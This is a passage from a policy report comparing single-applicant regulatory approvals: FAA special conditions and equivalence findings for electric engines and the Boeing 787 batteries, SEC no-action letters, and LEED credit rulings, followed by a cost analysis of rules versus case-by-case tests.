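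Congress gave EPA more direct power over HFCs in the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020. EPA has used it to restrict HFCs in many kinds of new equipment, so a refrigerant can be acceptable under SNAP and still be illegal for a particular use. In May 2026 the agency extended deadlines or adjusted requirements for supermarket systems and several other uses, according to EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026). NRDC's *Petition for Review* (2026), dated 20 July, challenges that rule in court. The original 2023 limits did not apply to refrigerants that companies put into existing equipment, the only use for which Determination 39 accepted R-471A and R-480A.

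## The Federal Aviation Administration's approvals for novel aircraft designs

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, approves the design of a new aircraft, engine or propeller by issuing a type certificate. To get one, the maker has to show that the design meets the FAA's airworthiness standards, such as part 25 of its regulations for large airliners and part 33 for engines. Part 33 was written in the mid-1960s for engines that burn fuel, so it is poorly suited to electric motors.

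A maker with a new aircraft design needs a decision from the FAA before it can start selling, whereas a maker of refrigerants can start under the EPA's rules if the agency hasn't responded within a fixed period. The FAA has three instruments for reaching a decision without amending the standards.

### Issue papers, equivalence findings and special conditions

Sometimes the existing rule suits a new design and the only open question is how to prove compliance. FAA staff and the applicant then work out an answer in an issue paper, which records both sides' positions and the conclusion. The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (Order 8110.112A, 2014) includes a sample about a maker that wants to use titanium engine mounts. Engine mounts must be fireproof, which the regulations define as "equivalent to steel", but titanium may carry less load than steel when hot. The FAA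 keeps the requirement and has the maker show compliance with a test in which a flame at 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit heats the mount for 15 minutes. For at least the first five minutes, the mount must bear the full loads expected in flight. After that, the maker may assume that the crew has shut the engine down, and a different set of loads applies.

When a design can't meet the literal words of a rule but has features that compensate, the FAA can make a finding of equivalent level of safety. For instance, part 25 requires a simple magnetic compass in the cockpit. Some manufacturers prefer an electronic standby instrument that takes its heading from a magnetic sensor elsewhere in the aircraft, and they need an equivalence finding to use it. Of the three regulatory instruments, this one is closest to the committee's approval of the electronic lock. It also provides a clearer basis for comparison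 than the nuclear regulator's "acceptable level of quality and safety", because the design has to match the safety that the particular rule was meant to provide.

When a design has a "novel or unusual" feature that existing rules do not adequately cover, the FAA issues special conditions, which are extra standards for that product. They may contain only what is needed to match the level of safety that the existing rules were meant to provide, and the FAA may not use them to raise its standards for designs without novel features. Special conditions add requirements, unlike an equivalence finding, which lets the manufacturer meet an existing requirement in another way.

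The procedures also differ. The FAA issues special conditions through rulemaking, with notice and comment, and they become part of the legal basis for the certificate. Each set still covers only one product, and the FAA states that it is "not a rule of general applicability". The FAA makes an equivalence finding without a proposal or comment period, and the public can read about it in a memorandum after the FAA has decided.

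This division has the same weakness as the EPA's. Passengers can't object when the FAA finds that a substitute for required equipment is good enough, although a company can object in advance to new duties.

The FAA can also grant an exemption from a rule, which is a waiver in the sense used earlier.

### How an issue paper reaches a conclusion

All three instruments start with an issue paper. The FAA introduced these papers because its staff used to handle problems through conversations and letters, and many disagreements came to light only late in a project. Under the order, a paper has four stages:

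1. FAA staff state the issue and give the background.
2. They add the FAA's position, including what the applicant must do. Most papers start here. For an equivalence finding the applicant's position comes first, since the FAA has nothing to assess until somebody asks.
3. They add the applicant's position, usually word for word. Either side may revise its position, and the paper keeps the dates.
4. They write the conclusion, which sets out the final requirements.

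The project manager, who works in a local certification office, must first get that office's managers to agree. Depending on the subject, the project manager also consults maintenance or manufacturing specialists, and must involve the FAA's chief scientific advisers in significant questions about state-of-the-art technology. The paper then goes to the part of the FAA with final authority over standards for that kind of product, which the order calls the accountable directorate. (The FAA has since reorganised these offices.) The directorate compares the paper with similar ones from other projects and must sign every version that goes to the applicant, so a local office can't give one company easier terms than another without the directorate knowing.

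If FAA officials disagree among themselves, managers at the local office or the directorate decide. If the applicant disagrees, the FAA can still write its conclusion after giving the applicant a chance to comment on its full position. Any later appeal must include new information or a new proposal. The FAA does not issue a certificate to an applicant that doesn't comply.

For an equivalence finding, the local office also drafts a memorandum, which must identify the rule, describe the features that do not meet it and those that compensate, and explain why the result is as safe as the rule intended. The directorate must approve the memorandum before the FAA issues the certificate. The FAA then publishes it without proprietary information and lists its number on the certificate's data sheet or, for some modifications, among the certificate's conditions. For special conditions, the FAA bases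 its proposal in the Federal Register on the wording in the issue paper.

Issue papers are harder to obtain. The FAA may release a closed one after removing sensitive material to the applicant's satisfaction, but it can withhold open papers, which it treats as internal deliberation. An outsider can usually find out what standard a new design had to meet but will have more trouble finding out what test the FAA accepted as proof.

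### Electric engines: magniX, Safran and ZeroAvia

In April 2019 an American company, magniX, applied for a certificate for two electric engines. The FAA had never certified an engine that relied mainly on electricity for propulsion. In December 2018 the standards body ASTM had published F3338-18, a specification for electric propulsion units that a committee of international agencies and companies wrote to help certify such engines. The FAA drew on this specification, part 33 and magniX's data to write its first conditions for an electric engine, *Special Conditions* (2021).

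Some of the conditions apply existing rules that formally cover only piston and turbine engines, such as those on materials and engine mounts. Others adapt a rule to the new technology. For example, makers normally take an engine apart after its endurance test to look for damage, but this would destroy some electronic parts. The conditions let magniX leave such parts whole if it sets life limits for them based on the tests. Still others address dangers that fuel-burning engines don't have, such as arc faults, which are discharges between high-voltage conductors that can start a fire.

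Eleven organisations and two individuals commented on the proposal, including GE, Rolls-Royce, Airbus and the Canadian and European aviation regulators. The FAA changed the text in several places in response. For GE, it added a requirement to specify the cooling fluid. For Textron, an aircraft maker, it added limits on engine temperature and tightened the wording on when magniX could do without a casing strong enough to contain a broken rotor. One of the individuals worried that grease in the main bearings might wear out long after certification, so the FAA added a life limit for the lubricant.

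The FAA turned down many other suggestions, often because the conditions covered only magniX's two engines. The Canadian regulator asked about engines that can feed power back to the aircraft and engines that control propeller pitch. The FAA replied that magniX's engines did neither.

Safran, a French manufacturer, also commented. It applied for approval of its own electric engine eight days after the FAA published the magniX proposal. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for Safran drew on the ASTM specification, the magniX conditions and Safran's data. In December 2024, the FAA also issued conditions for an engine by BETA Technologies, another American company.

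ZeroAvia applied in May 2024 for approval of a 600-kilowatt engine. It plans to combine the engine with hydrogen fuel cells and fit it first to the Cessna Caravan, a small aircraft. According to CAPA's *FAA publishes special conditions for ZeroAvia electric engine* (2026), the company had already agreed on two issue papers with the FAA. One established which regulations applied, and the other set out the special conditions but left the means of compliance for later. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) for ZeroAvia again cite the 2018 ASTM specification and the magniX conditions.

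| Engine maker | Applied | Proposal published | Final conditions published | Application to proposal | Proposal to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| magniX | 18 April 2019 | 19 Nov 2020 | 27 Sept 2021 | 19 months | 10 months |
| Safran | 27 Nov 2020 | 20 March 2024 | 27 Dec 2024 | 40 months | 9 months |
| ZeroAvia | 3 May 2024 | 8 Jan 2026 | 18 March 2026 | 20 months | 2 months |

A template seems to have helped mainly after the FAA published its proposal. ZeroAvia's proposal drew no comments and became final in ten weeks, but the FAA took as long to publish it as it had taken for magniX, when there was no earlier electric engine to use as a template. These intervals don't measure the FAA's speed alone, because they include time the companies spent on their own designs, and Safran was asking the FAA to validate a European certificate that was still pending.

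The FAA also skipped the usual 30-day wait before ZeroAvia's conditions took effect, because certification was "imminent". The company may have welcomed the earlier date. The aviation news service AIN (2026) cited a January report that ZeroAvia had cut about half of its roughly 300 staff after raising less money than it expected.

The ZeroAvia conditions include several points that the FAA had declined to add for magniX. They cover power that the engine feeds back to the aircraft, and they apply the rule on propeller pitch control. They also require ZeroAvia to document the electrical supply to the engine's control system, including voltage limits. The wording of this requirement is close to what the Canadian regulator had proposed for magniX. The FAA doesn't explain where these additions came from, and some may reflect differences between the engines. Still, a comment rejected because it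 doesn't apply to one product may be useful when the FAA writes conditions for the next.

An added provision lets ZeroAvia show compliance by any means the FAA accepts, "which may include consensus standards". The FAA has left the means of compliance open, even in rules written for a single engine. It has also left much of the technical judgement for later, using phrases such as "acceptable to the Administrator" throughout. For example, ZeroAvia must run an endurance test, but the FAA decides case by case whether the test is hard enough. The public could comment on the requirement to run a test, but not on the test itself.

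### Turning one-off decisions into precedents

Special conditions apply only to the model they name and to any model with the same novel feature that the maker later adds to its certificate. Safran added two models to its application in January 2025, before it had a certificate, so the FAA had to amend Safran's conditions. The amendment left the requirements "substantively unchanged" but did not take effect until January 2026.

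A manufacturer has no right to rely on special conditions issued to a rival, but it can ask for the same treatment. The FAA publishes lists of known certification issues to make this easier. The *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026) identifies which features of large airliners will need special conditions, which may need an issue paper and which the FAA's written guidance already covers. For side-stick controls and the crashworthiness of composite fuselages, it cites earlier special conditions by number, and the FAA invites applicants to propose similar ones. Applicants can therefore find out roughly what the FAA will require before filing, although the FAA still has to issue conditions for the new model.

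The lists also show the FAA turning case-by-case approvals into rules. The FAA used to issue special conditions for aircraft whose automatic flight controls affect the loads on the structure. An amendment to part 25 added a rule on this, and a maker that complies with it no longer needs the conditions. The same amendment removed the need for an equivalence finding on certain failure criteria. Short of rulemaking, the order encourages staff to treat an issue paper they use unchanged on many projects as mature policy and turn it into published guidance. As of March 2026, the FAA had not codified its special conditions for electric engines and was still writing them for one maker at a time.

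### The Boeing 787's batteries

The Boeing 787 uses two large lithium-ion batteries, one as the main battery and one to start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. The existing rule on aircraft batteries was written for older chemistries, so the FAA issued special conditions for the 787 in October 2007.

The FAA knew about the main danger and warned in its notice that lithium-ion batteries were more prone than older types to thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself faster than it can lose the heat. One of the nine conditions required a design that would prevent "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". Another required protection against the heat from a short circuit in the battery or in any of its cells. The pilots' union asked that the crew have a way to put out a battery fire. The FAA declined because it thought other means of controlling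 a fire would be enough.

Boeing then had to show that the batteries complied. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire, Japan Airlines Boeing 787-8* (2014), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, describes how Boeing did so. In its safety assessment, Boeing treated overcharging as the only failure that could set a battery on fire, and it designed protections against overcharging. It assumed that a short circuit inside a cell would make that cell release smoke but would not start a fire or spread to the other seven cells. This assumption rested partly on a test in which the battery's manufacturer drove a nail into a cell, which produced smoke but no fire. Boeing also looked at how similar cells had performed for other companies, and estimated that a 787 battery would vent smoke about once in 10 million flight hours.

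The FAA certified the 787 in August 2011. On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston, and mechanics saw flames at the auxiliary battery's case. Nine days later, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed in flight over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. By then, the whole fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours.

If Boeing's estimate had been right, the expected number of events in that time would have been

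52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052

Two failures occurred, so the observed rate was at least one per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times Boeing's estimate. Two failures are too few to measure the true rate precisely, but enough to reject the estimate. If failures were independent and as rare as Boeing thought, the chance of two or more by then was about 1 in 74,000.

The FAA grounded the 787 in the United States on the day of the second failure, and regulators elsewhere followed. It could do this because its power over unsafe aircraft extends to those already in service. The EPA had no comparable power under section 612 over companies that had already switched to HFCs. The 787s stayed on the ground until the FAA approved a modified battery installation in April.

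The NTSB concluded that a short circuit inside one cell had started the Boston fire and that the heat had spread to the neighbouring cells. It blamed Boeing for failing to design for the worst effects of such a short circuit, and the FAA for failing to notice this during certification. Both the FAA's own engineers and Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had reviewed the safety assessment without catching the error. The investigators also found it hard to trace each special condition through Boeing's assumptions and design requirements to a particular test. They thought this had probably contributed to the FAA's failure to see the need for a thermal runaway test.

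### Was the approval too narrow, or the evidence too weak?

The argument for blaming the evidence is that the special conditions already prohibited what happened at Boston. In a battery that met them, one overheating cell would not have set off the others, so the mistake was accepting that this battery met them. If the FAA had put the same words into part 25 for every airliner and accepted the same nail test, the fire would still have happened. The NTSB's recommendations largely fit this reading. The board asked the FAA to require tests that force one cell into thermal runaway, with the battery installed as it would be on the aircraft and under the conditions that produce the most severe outcome.

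The argument against item-limited approval is that it tends to produce this kind of weak evidence. A regulator writes rules for one product when the technology is new and the regulator has the least experience to check the maker's claims against. The maker knows the product best and supplies most of the assumptions. A rule for all airliners would probably have interested battery laboratories and rival manufacturers, some of whom might have asked what a short circuit could do. Consistent with this argument, the NTSB recommended that the FAA set up panels of independent experts, where practicable, early in the certification of new technology.

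The first reading seems stronger, because the 787 conditions went through public notice and comment. More comments on their wording would not have exposed the nail test, which came later, at a much less public stage. But the second reading explains why so few people could question that test. An expert panel could have examined the test without a general rule on lithium-ion batteries.

The repair was also specific to the 787. Boeing separated the cells better and put each battery in a steel enclosure that vents smoke outside the aircraft, so that a cell could fail without endangering the aircraft. In January 2014 a cell failed in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Tokyo's Narita airport, and the enclosure contained the damage.

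## Rulings for a single applicant: securities no-action letters and green-building credits

The FAA issues special conditions for one aircraft or engine and then invites other makers to propose similar ones. An approval for a single applicant often spreads in this way, whether or not the approving body intended it. Two bodies with long experience of this are the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, and the U.S. Green Building Council, a private non-profit that runs a rating system for buildings.

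### What a no-action letter promises

A company that isn't sure whether a plan would violate securities law can describe it to the SEC's staff and ask for a no-action letter. If the staff agree, they reply that, on the facts and representations in the request, they would not recommend that the Commission take enforcement action. The SEC's *No-Action Letters*, a guide for investors, adds that the relief depends on those particular facts and that the staff may later change their position. Like the FTC's statement on age checks, the letter is only a promise not to enforce, but the staff make it to one applicant, without a vote by the commissioners.

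According to ACUS's *SEC No-Action Letters Under Section 4 of the Securities Act* (1970), most advisory letters from the Division of Corporation Finance settled whether a stockholder could sell stock without registering it. The letters were not originally meant mainly to inform others about the staff's policies.

Today the SEC makes it easy for outsiders to use the letters. eCFR's *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications* reproduces a regulation that provides for publishing requests and replies, with some exceptions. In the SEC's guide, *Division of Trading and Markets No-Action, Exemptive, and Interpretive Letters*, the staff encourage applicants to research the law before they write and point them to earlier letters. According to the guide, the staff may sometimes let other people rely on a letter if their facts are "substantially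 similar".

A lawyer whose client's facts resemble those in an earlier no-action letter has little reason to request another. A new request takes time, incurs fees, reveals the client's plans to competitors and might be refused. The SEC staff would also find it awkward to pursue one firm for something they had told another it could do. The main risk is that the lawyer misjudges how similar the two cases are, because nobody outside the SEC knows for certain which facts mattered to the staff.

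### Two letters from 2025

DoubleZero gives blockchains and similar systems access to fast fibre-optic links. The companies that supply the links earn DoubleZero's own token, 2Z, in proportion to the traffic they carry, as Axios' *SEC issues rare "no-action" letter for crypto token* (2025) explained. The DoubleZero Foundation, a Cayman Islands company set up to support the network, wanted to know whether it had to register these payments as securities.

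Section 5 of the Securities Act requires anyone who offers or sells a security to register it, unless an exemption applies. Under a long-standing Supreme Court test, a token can count as a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from other people's efforts. DoubleZero's suppliers don't fit this description well, because they earn their tokens by carrying traffic.

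On 29 September 2025 the Division of Corporation Finance agreed not to recommend enforcement under Section 5. It also agreed that DoubleZero need not register the tokens as a class of equity securities under another statute, according to Mayer Brown's *Division of Corporation Finance Issues No Action Letter to DoubleZero Foundation* (2025). The relief covered "programmatic transfers", meaning the kind of payments the request described. It did not settle how the foundation might sell tokens to investors.

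Cieplak, Dudek and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *SEC Staff Issues No-Action Letter for DePIN Token Distributions* that the staff gave no legal analysis of their own. The staff also warned that different facts might lead to a different conclusion, as The Block reported in *SEC grants DePIN project DoubleZero no-action relief over token distribution* (2025). If a second network paid its suppliers in the same way but also advertised that its token would rise in price, a reader of the letter couldn't tell whether the staff would treat that network differently.

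People still generalised from the letter. Cooley's *DoubleZero Secures No-Action Relief From SEC* (2025), a press release from the foundation's lawyers, presented it as a potential path for other crypto projects. The release also claimed that the letter "clarifies" that the distributions are not subject to registration, but the staff promised less than that, at least on Section 5. A week later *Crypto* (2025), a post on a blog for corporate lawyers, called the letter a "roadmap". Cieplak and colleagues thought the letter supported the view that tokens a network distributes automatically as incentives are not securities.

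IoTeX, another token project, went further and drew four lessons from the letter for its own business in *SEC's DePIN No-Action Letter*. It took the reasoning from a public statement by SEC commissioner Hester Peirce, who had explained why such tokens differ from company shares. Peirce had not written the letter, so readers were inferring the staff's reasons from someone else's remarks.

Pryor Cashman's *No Trouble for DoubleZero* describes DoubleZero's no-action letter as the SEC's first on digital assets in nearly five years, so companies had few others to study. For much of that time, Axios reported, the SEC had told the industry to "come in and talk to us", and companies complained that doing so only invited enforcement. A no-action process gives companies little predictability if they are afraid to use it.

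In December 2025, SEC staff issued a no-action letter to the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the central depository for US securities. The letter lets DTC run a three-year pilot in which banks and brokers can have their rights to some securities recorded on a blockchain. It may affect many people, but it set almost no precedent because no other company's situation is substantially similar. Sidley's *The Depository Trust Company Gets SEC OK to Tokenize Securities* (2025) describes DTC's position as a natural monopoly.

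Cieplak, Dudek and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Staff Issues No-Action Letter for DTC's Tokenization Pilot*, list the safeguards: only registered digital wallets may hold the tokens, the tokens don't count as collateral or for settlement at DTC during the pilot, and DTC must report extensively to the SEC. Mayer Brown notes that the letter lets the pilot start much sooner than the usual process of filing a rule change and waiting for approval. The number of applicants a ruling covers is evidently a poor guide to how much procedure it should require.

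### When the staff stop answering

The SEC's staff have no general duty to answer a request, but for decades they informally refereed disputes between companies and their shareholders. A shareholder who wants a vote on, say, a company's climate reporting can ask the company to include a proposal in the materials it sends before its annual meeting. Rule 14a-8 lets the company exclude the proposal on certain grounds. A company that wanted to do so notified the SEC and usually asked for a no-action letter.

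On 17 November 2025 the Division of Corporation Finance announced that it would not answer most of these requests until October 2026. Its reasons included limited resources and time after a long government shutdown, as quoted in Deloitte's *SEC Releases Statement Related to Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2025). The decision also covered requests already pending, according to K&L Gates' *SEC No Longer a "Referee" in the Shareholder Proposal Process*. The staff made one exception, according to Ropes & Gray, and would still consider claims that state corporate law made a proposal an improper subject for a shareholder vote.

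For everything else, the staff offered a substitute. If a company stated without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for leaving out a proposal, the staff would reply that they did not object, relying solely on that statement. Such a letter might reassure the company, but it would be useless as precedent because the staff had formed no view of the facts.

The substitute lasted nine months. On 14 August 2026 the division stopped sending letters of non-objection and stopped answering these requests entirely, including those under the one exception, which nobody had used that season. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) explained that the division wanted its staff to concentrate on reviewing companies' filings, and that companies and shareholders already had extensive guidance. It quoted a 1976 Commission release which made clear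 that the staff did not have to respond. Companies must still notify the SEC when they intend to leave a proposal out.

The old letters still help a company with a familiar kind of proposal, which can look up how the staff treated similar ones, but they will help less each year as new subjects come up. The change probably also favours companies over shareholders, since a company can now leave a proposal out on its own judgement and a shareholder who disagrees may have to sue. Unlike the FTC's applicants, those who depend on a staff practice have no deadline they can cite. The staff ended this practice with a statement that took effect the same day.

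### Credit rulings in LEED

The Green Building Council's rating system is called LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design). A building must meet a set of prerequisites, and it earns points towards certification by meeting optional "credits", such as those for saving energy or being near public transport. If LEED's text doesn't anticipate a project's circumstances, the project's designers can ask beforehand whether their approach will qualify. The answer is called a credit interpretation ruling, though it can also approve an alternative that the text does not permit.

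Until 2009 the Council published these rulings, and other projects could cite them. Reviewers could also use them against a project. For example, Dickinson College, according to its certification documents, claimed a public transport credit for a building with a shuttle that ran only during holidays and breaks. The reviewer cited a February 2003 ruling, made for another project under an earlier version of LEED, and found that the shuttle did not satisfy it. The college could submit a new request if it disagreed.

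Some rulings changed the standard for everyone. The Council's members had voted to approve the energy savings needed for each number of points. A guidebook for version 2.0 then added a table of points for results in between. For example, if the approved text gave two points for saving 20% and four for saving 30%, such a table might give three for 25%. People objected that the members had not approved the added points, and during the debate the Council removed an amendment containing the corrected table from its website. The guidebook for version 2.1 left the table out.

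The LEED steering committee nevertheless decided that projects under both versions would use the table, "for administrative consistency". The Council announced this in a credit ruling, which the practitioners' website LEEDuser reproduces. In a companion ruling, also on LEEDuser, the Council did the same for a second credit and acknowledged that the table differed from the requirements the members had approved. A project team that read only the approved text would not have known how many points its building could earn.

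### The split between project rulings and precedents

From 26 June 2009, the Council's staff and volunteer technical groups no longer reviewed the rulings, so each ruling applied only to the project that had requested it. Projects under version 2 could keep using rulings requested before that date until the Council retired them or wrote them into its general guidance. Green Building Law Update's *Why Do Non-Public CIRs Mean LEEDigation* (2009), which quotes the Council's notice, predicted that the change would bring more lawsuits over LEED.

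Projects under the new version, LEED 2009, could not rely on the old rulings, though LEEDuser suggested reading them for ideas. New rulings were not public, and even the designers who received one could not cite it for their next building. One user of LEEDuser's forum complained that reviewers were now inconsistent with each other and that designers were losing credibility with their clients. The user admitted that the evidence was anecdotal, but better evidence was hard to get because the rulings were unpublished.

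According to LEEDuser's *USGBC's New LEED Interpretations Similar to Old Precedent-Setting CIRs* (2011), the Council made the change because LEED had grown, certification had moved to a separate body, GBCI, and the Council wanted only rulings that deserved it to influence the standard. Archiroots' *LEED Interpretation vs CIR* (2026), an analysis of the Council's database by a firm that trains people for LEED exams, counts 535 published rulings for 2008 alone, or about ten a week.

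*USGBC to Offer Precedent-Setting "LEED Interpretations," Along with CIRs* (Roberts, August 2010) reported that the Council planned to restore precedent-setting rulings. It did so on 28 February 2011, after 20 months without them, by creating a second kind of ruling, the LEED Interpretation.

| | Project ruling, 2011 | LEED Interpretation, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by | GBCI's review team | Council staff and technical committees |
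| Time to answer | 3–4 weeks | 3–6 months |
| Fee | $220 | A further $180 for members, $380 for others |
| Published | No | Yes, every quarter |
| Applies to | The project that asked | All projects it is marked as covering |

Projects had to follow any Interpretation published before they registered, but later ones were optional. Anyone could appeal an Interpretation for free. A team could ask for both rulings at once and use the quick one while it waited for the Interpretation. If the two conflicted, the team could follow either on that project. When critics complained about the cost and the possible conflicts, the Council's staff replied that speed and precedent "just can't happen in a single ruling" (*USGBC responses to comments on LEED Interpretations*).

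An Interpretation can change how a project's energy performance is measured. A tenant fitting out an office earns energy points by comparing a computer model of the planned office with a baseline model, which normally has the walls, roof and windows of a new building. In Interpretation 10454, from October 2016, the Council allowed the baseline to have the building's existing ones instead, but the project must then show a 5% improvement to meet the prerequisite, according to the Canada Green Building Council's *Reviewer Insight* (2019).

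Suppose an office in an old building would use 95 units of energy a year. A baseline with modern walls uses 90, so the office looks worse than the baseline, although the tenant can't replace the walls. A baseline with the old walls uses 100, and the office just passes:

(100 − 95) ÷ 100 = 5%

This is a new method of compliance with its own numerical threshold, open to any project of that type. Other Interpretations only clarify existing wording. Under Interpretation 10474, from 2018, a prerequisite on tobacco smoke also covers cannabis, indoors and outdoors, according to CAGBC's *Reviewer Insight* (2018).

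Interpretations also build on each other, much as court decisions do. At least three of the questions published since 2015 open by citing an earlier Interpretation. One, about homes in California, cites a ruling that let such homes use the state's energy code.

### Unannounced rules and repeated work

If other people can rely on a ruling, it works as a rule for people who had no notice of it and no chance to object. Otherwise, the next applicant has to pay for an answer to the same question and may get a different one. Archiroots gives the current price of a project ruling as $250 per credit, so applicants for ten buildings with the same problem would pay $2,500 in total.

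The SEC's staff publish their no-action letters but promise nothing to readers other than the applicant. This takes little work and gives lawyers plenty of examples. But readers bear the risk of wrongly comparing their own case to the applicant's, and some may be small firms without specialist counsel. If an industry treats a letter as a guide, the staff have in practice set a policy that the public had no chance to comment on, even though the staff can withdraw it.

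The Council's arrangement is better in principle, because a ruling gets more scrutiny if more people must follow it. But one project had to pay, while most of the benefit went to others. A commenter on LEEDuser asked in 2012 why any team would pay. Others answered that an owner with several similar buildings would gain, and that some people would do it to help the movement.

Apparently this was not enough. Archiroots counts 469 Interpretations from 2010 to 2014, 91 in the next five years and only 24 from 2020 to July 2026. Some of the first group were project rulings left over from before the launch, and the firm also attributes part of the decline to clearer guidance in LEED itself. It reports that project teams can no longer request an Interpretation and instead ask for a project ruling, which the Council's staff may turn into an Interpretation if they think the question matters to others.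 Teams therefore no longer have to pay for the public benefit.

Of the 115 Interpretations published since 2015, Archiroots counts 51 as a clear yes and one as a flat no, and it infers that recent Interpretations overwhelmingly expand what is acceptable. The count is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the 51 include the cannabis ruling, where "yes" meant that a ban applied.

Project rulings are still unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how often GBCI answers the same question or whether its answers agree. The Council could publish the rulings without making them binding, as the SEC does with no-action letters. Designers would then see how reviewers had treated similar buildings, and reviewers would have to explain why their rulings differed. But designers would soon cite the rulings, as lawyers cite no-action letters, and rulings that no technical committee had checked would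 again influence the standard.

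## Predictability, legitimacy and flexibility compared across the cases

The table compares the main instruments from the six cases. The LEED entries follow the terms that the Green Building Council set in 2011.

| Instrument | Who may apply | Test | Who decides | Public heard first? | Time taken | Who may rely on it | Expiry or codification | Appeal or challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
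| ASME code case | Anyone who shows need and urgency | Committee's technical judgement | Consensus committee, then supervisory board | Yes | About a year | Anyone, if the purchaser and local authorities accept it | No expiry date; ends by incorporation or annulment | Appeal within ASME |
| NRC list of code cases | No application needed; staff review ASME's cases | As safe as the code | NRC, by rulemaking | Yes | 15 months for one case, over 4½ years for another | All licensed plants | Stays until a new rule | Court |
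| FTC consent method | Anyone | "Reasonably calculated" to ensure that a parent consents | Commissioners | Yes | 118–301 days | Anyone who follows the conditions | No expiry date; both approvals codified in 2025 | New application |
| EPA unrestricted acceptance | Maker of the substitute | No significantly greater risk than the alternatives | EPA | No | 7–16 months, but sales may start after 90 days | Anyone, for the listed use | Stays until a rule removes it | Court within 60 days, or a petition |
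| FAA equivalence finding | Applicant for a design approval | The safety that the rule was meant to provide | Local office and directorate | No | Runs alongside certification | That design | Some later made unnecessary by new rules | Within the FAA, with new information or a new proposal |
| FAA special conditions | Applicant with a novel design | The safety level of existing rules | FAA, by rulemaking | Yes | 22–49 months for three electric engines | That design; rivals may ask for the same | Some codified later | Within the FAA, as above |
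| SEC no-action letter | Anyone unsure about a plan | None; staff compare the facts with the law | Staff | No | No deadline | The applicant, sometimes others with similar facts | Staff may change their position | Staff need not answer at all |
| LEED Interpretation | Project team | Council's technical judgement | Council staff and technical committees | No | 3–6 months | All projects it covers | Binds projects that register later | Free appeal, open to anyone |

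### Predictability: when it pays to decide in advance

Applicants can predict a decision best when the criteria are already written down, but writing them costs money and some of the detail may never be used. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, worked out when the expense is worthwhile. He distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's content is decided. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles it before people act, whereas a standard, such as a ban on "excessive" speed, leaves a judge to decide afterwards what was excessive on a particular road. Because "standard" has another meaning in this report, we call his second category an "open-ended test".

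A rule usually takes more effort to write than an open-ended test but less to use. Under an open-ended test, people have to work out what the law requires before they act, and officials have to work it out again when they judge the result. The argument for a rule is therefore stronger the more often a question comes up.

Suppose the lock committee could write a detailed rule on electronic locks for $500,000, or a clause admitting any "equally secure" lock for $100,000. Under the rule, a pharmacy would spend $2,000 checking that its lock complied. Under the clause, each application would cost $42,000, including the applicant's evidence and the committee's time. The two cost the same when the number of cases, *n*, satisfies

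500,000 + 2,000*n* = 100,000 + 42,000*n*

so *n* = 400,000 ÷ 40,000 = 10. The clause is cheaper for up to nine cases and the rule is cheaper from the eleventh.

This assumes that every pharmacy has to apply separately, as plant owners do when they ask the NRC for an alternative under paragraph (z). The result changes if one approval is open to everyone. For twenty pharmacies that want the same lock, the totals are:

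- $540,000 with the detailed rule (500,000 + 20 × 2,000)
- $940,000 with separate applications (100,000 + 20 × 42,000)
- $180,000 with one approval that all of them may use (100,000 + 42,000 + 19 × 2,000)

The last figure explains much of the appeal of ASME's code cases and the FTC's approvals. Each body does the work of deciding only when somebody proposes a measure, and everyone else can then treat the decision as a rule.

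But these sums leave out mistakes, and a mistake in an open approval affects everyone who relies on it. Suppose that in 5% of cases the single approval lets through a bad lock that the slower rulemaking would catch. With twenty pharmacies using the approval, the expected extra loss is 0.05 × 20 = 1 times the loss from a bad lock at one pharmacy. The single approval saves $360,000 compared with the rule, so rulemaking is worth its cost if a bad lock would cost each pharmacy more than that. A bad lock on a medicine cabinet probably wouldn't cost that much, but a bad reactor weld easily could.

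Kaplow's comparison also assumes that compliance costs are public knowledge. But the applicant usually knows its product and its costs better than the officials, and a decision on one product depends heavily on what the applicant shows them. Boeing's nail test is the clearest example.

Kaplow separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A body can write a long and detailed list in advance, although people often complain that lists are crude and that only case-by-case judgement can deal with complicated facts. The NRC's guides, for example, attach separate conditions to many individual code cases. If a list is too crude, adding entries may be enough to fix it.

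Most of the approvals in the table fall between Kaplow's two categories. The body writes the clause first, then decides whether a measure satisfies it before anyone uses that measure, so the applicant doesn't risk using one that is later rejected. The FTC also lets an operator take that risk by using an unlisted consent method without asking first.

Published reasons seem to have helped applicants more than precise tests did. The FTC's "reasonably calculated" test is vague, but anyone who read the AssertID and Imperium letters could tell that the agency wanted evidence of how a method performs in real use. The FAA's equivalence test is more exact, yet much of what applicants need to know about acceptable proof is in issue papers that are hard to obtain. The SEC staff's letter to DoubleZero contained no analysis, so other companies had to guess which facts had mattered.

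Only a deadline, not the reasons given for decisions, helps people predict how long a decision will take. Even with a deadline, the FTC met its 120-day limit in just three of seven decisions.

### Legitimacy: interpreting a rule and making one

An agency can usually interpret its regulation without notice and comment, but needs notice and comment to add a binding requirement. It can be hard to tell which the agency has done, as in Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture (1996), a federal appeals court case. The department's regulation required dealers in wild animals to keep them in "structurally sound" enclosures. An internal memorandum said that dangerous animals needed a perimeter fence eight feet high, and the department penalised a dealer whose fence was six feet. The court held that the department could not derive the eight-foot requirement from "structurally sound" by interpretation.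 Seven and a half feet would have fitted the words as well, so the department had made a choice and should have taken comments on it.

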